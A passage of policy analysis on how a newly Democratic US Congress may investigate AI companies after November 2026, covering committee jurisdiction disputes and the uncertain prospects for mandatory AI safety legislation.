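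Congress may ask more questions next year. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so Republicans, including Hawley, will lose control of the Senate's committees. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies. Some are also lobbying against a single select panel on AI to protect their committees' jurisdiction. Several committees might then question the same company about the same breach, each with a few staff who understand the logs. Legislation is less certain. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan support for mandatory safety frameworks, but notes that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law hard to predict.
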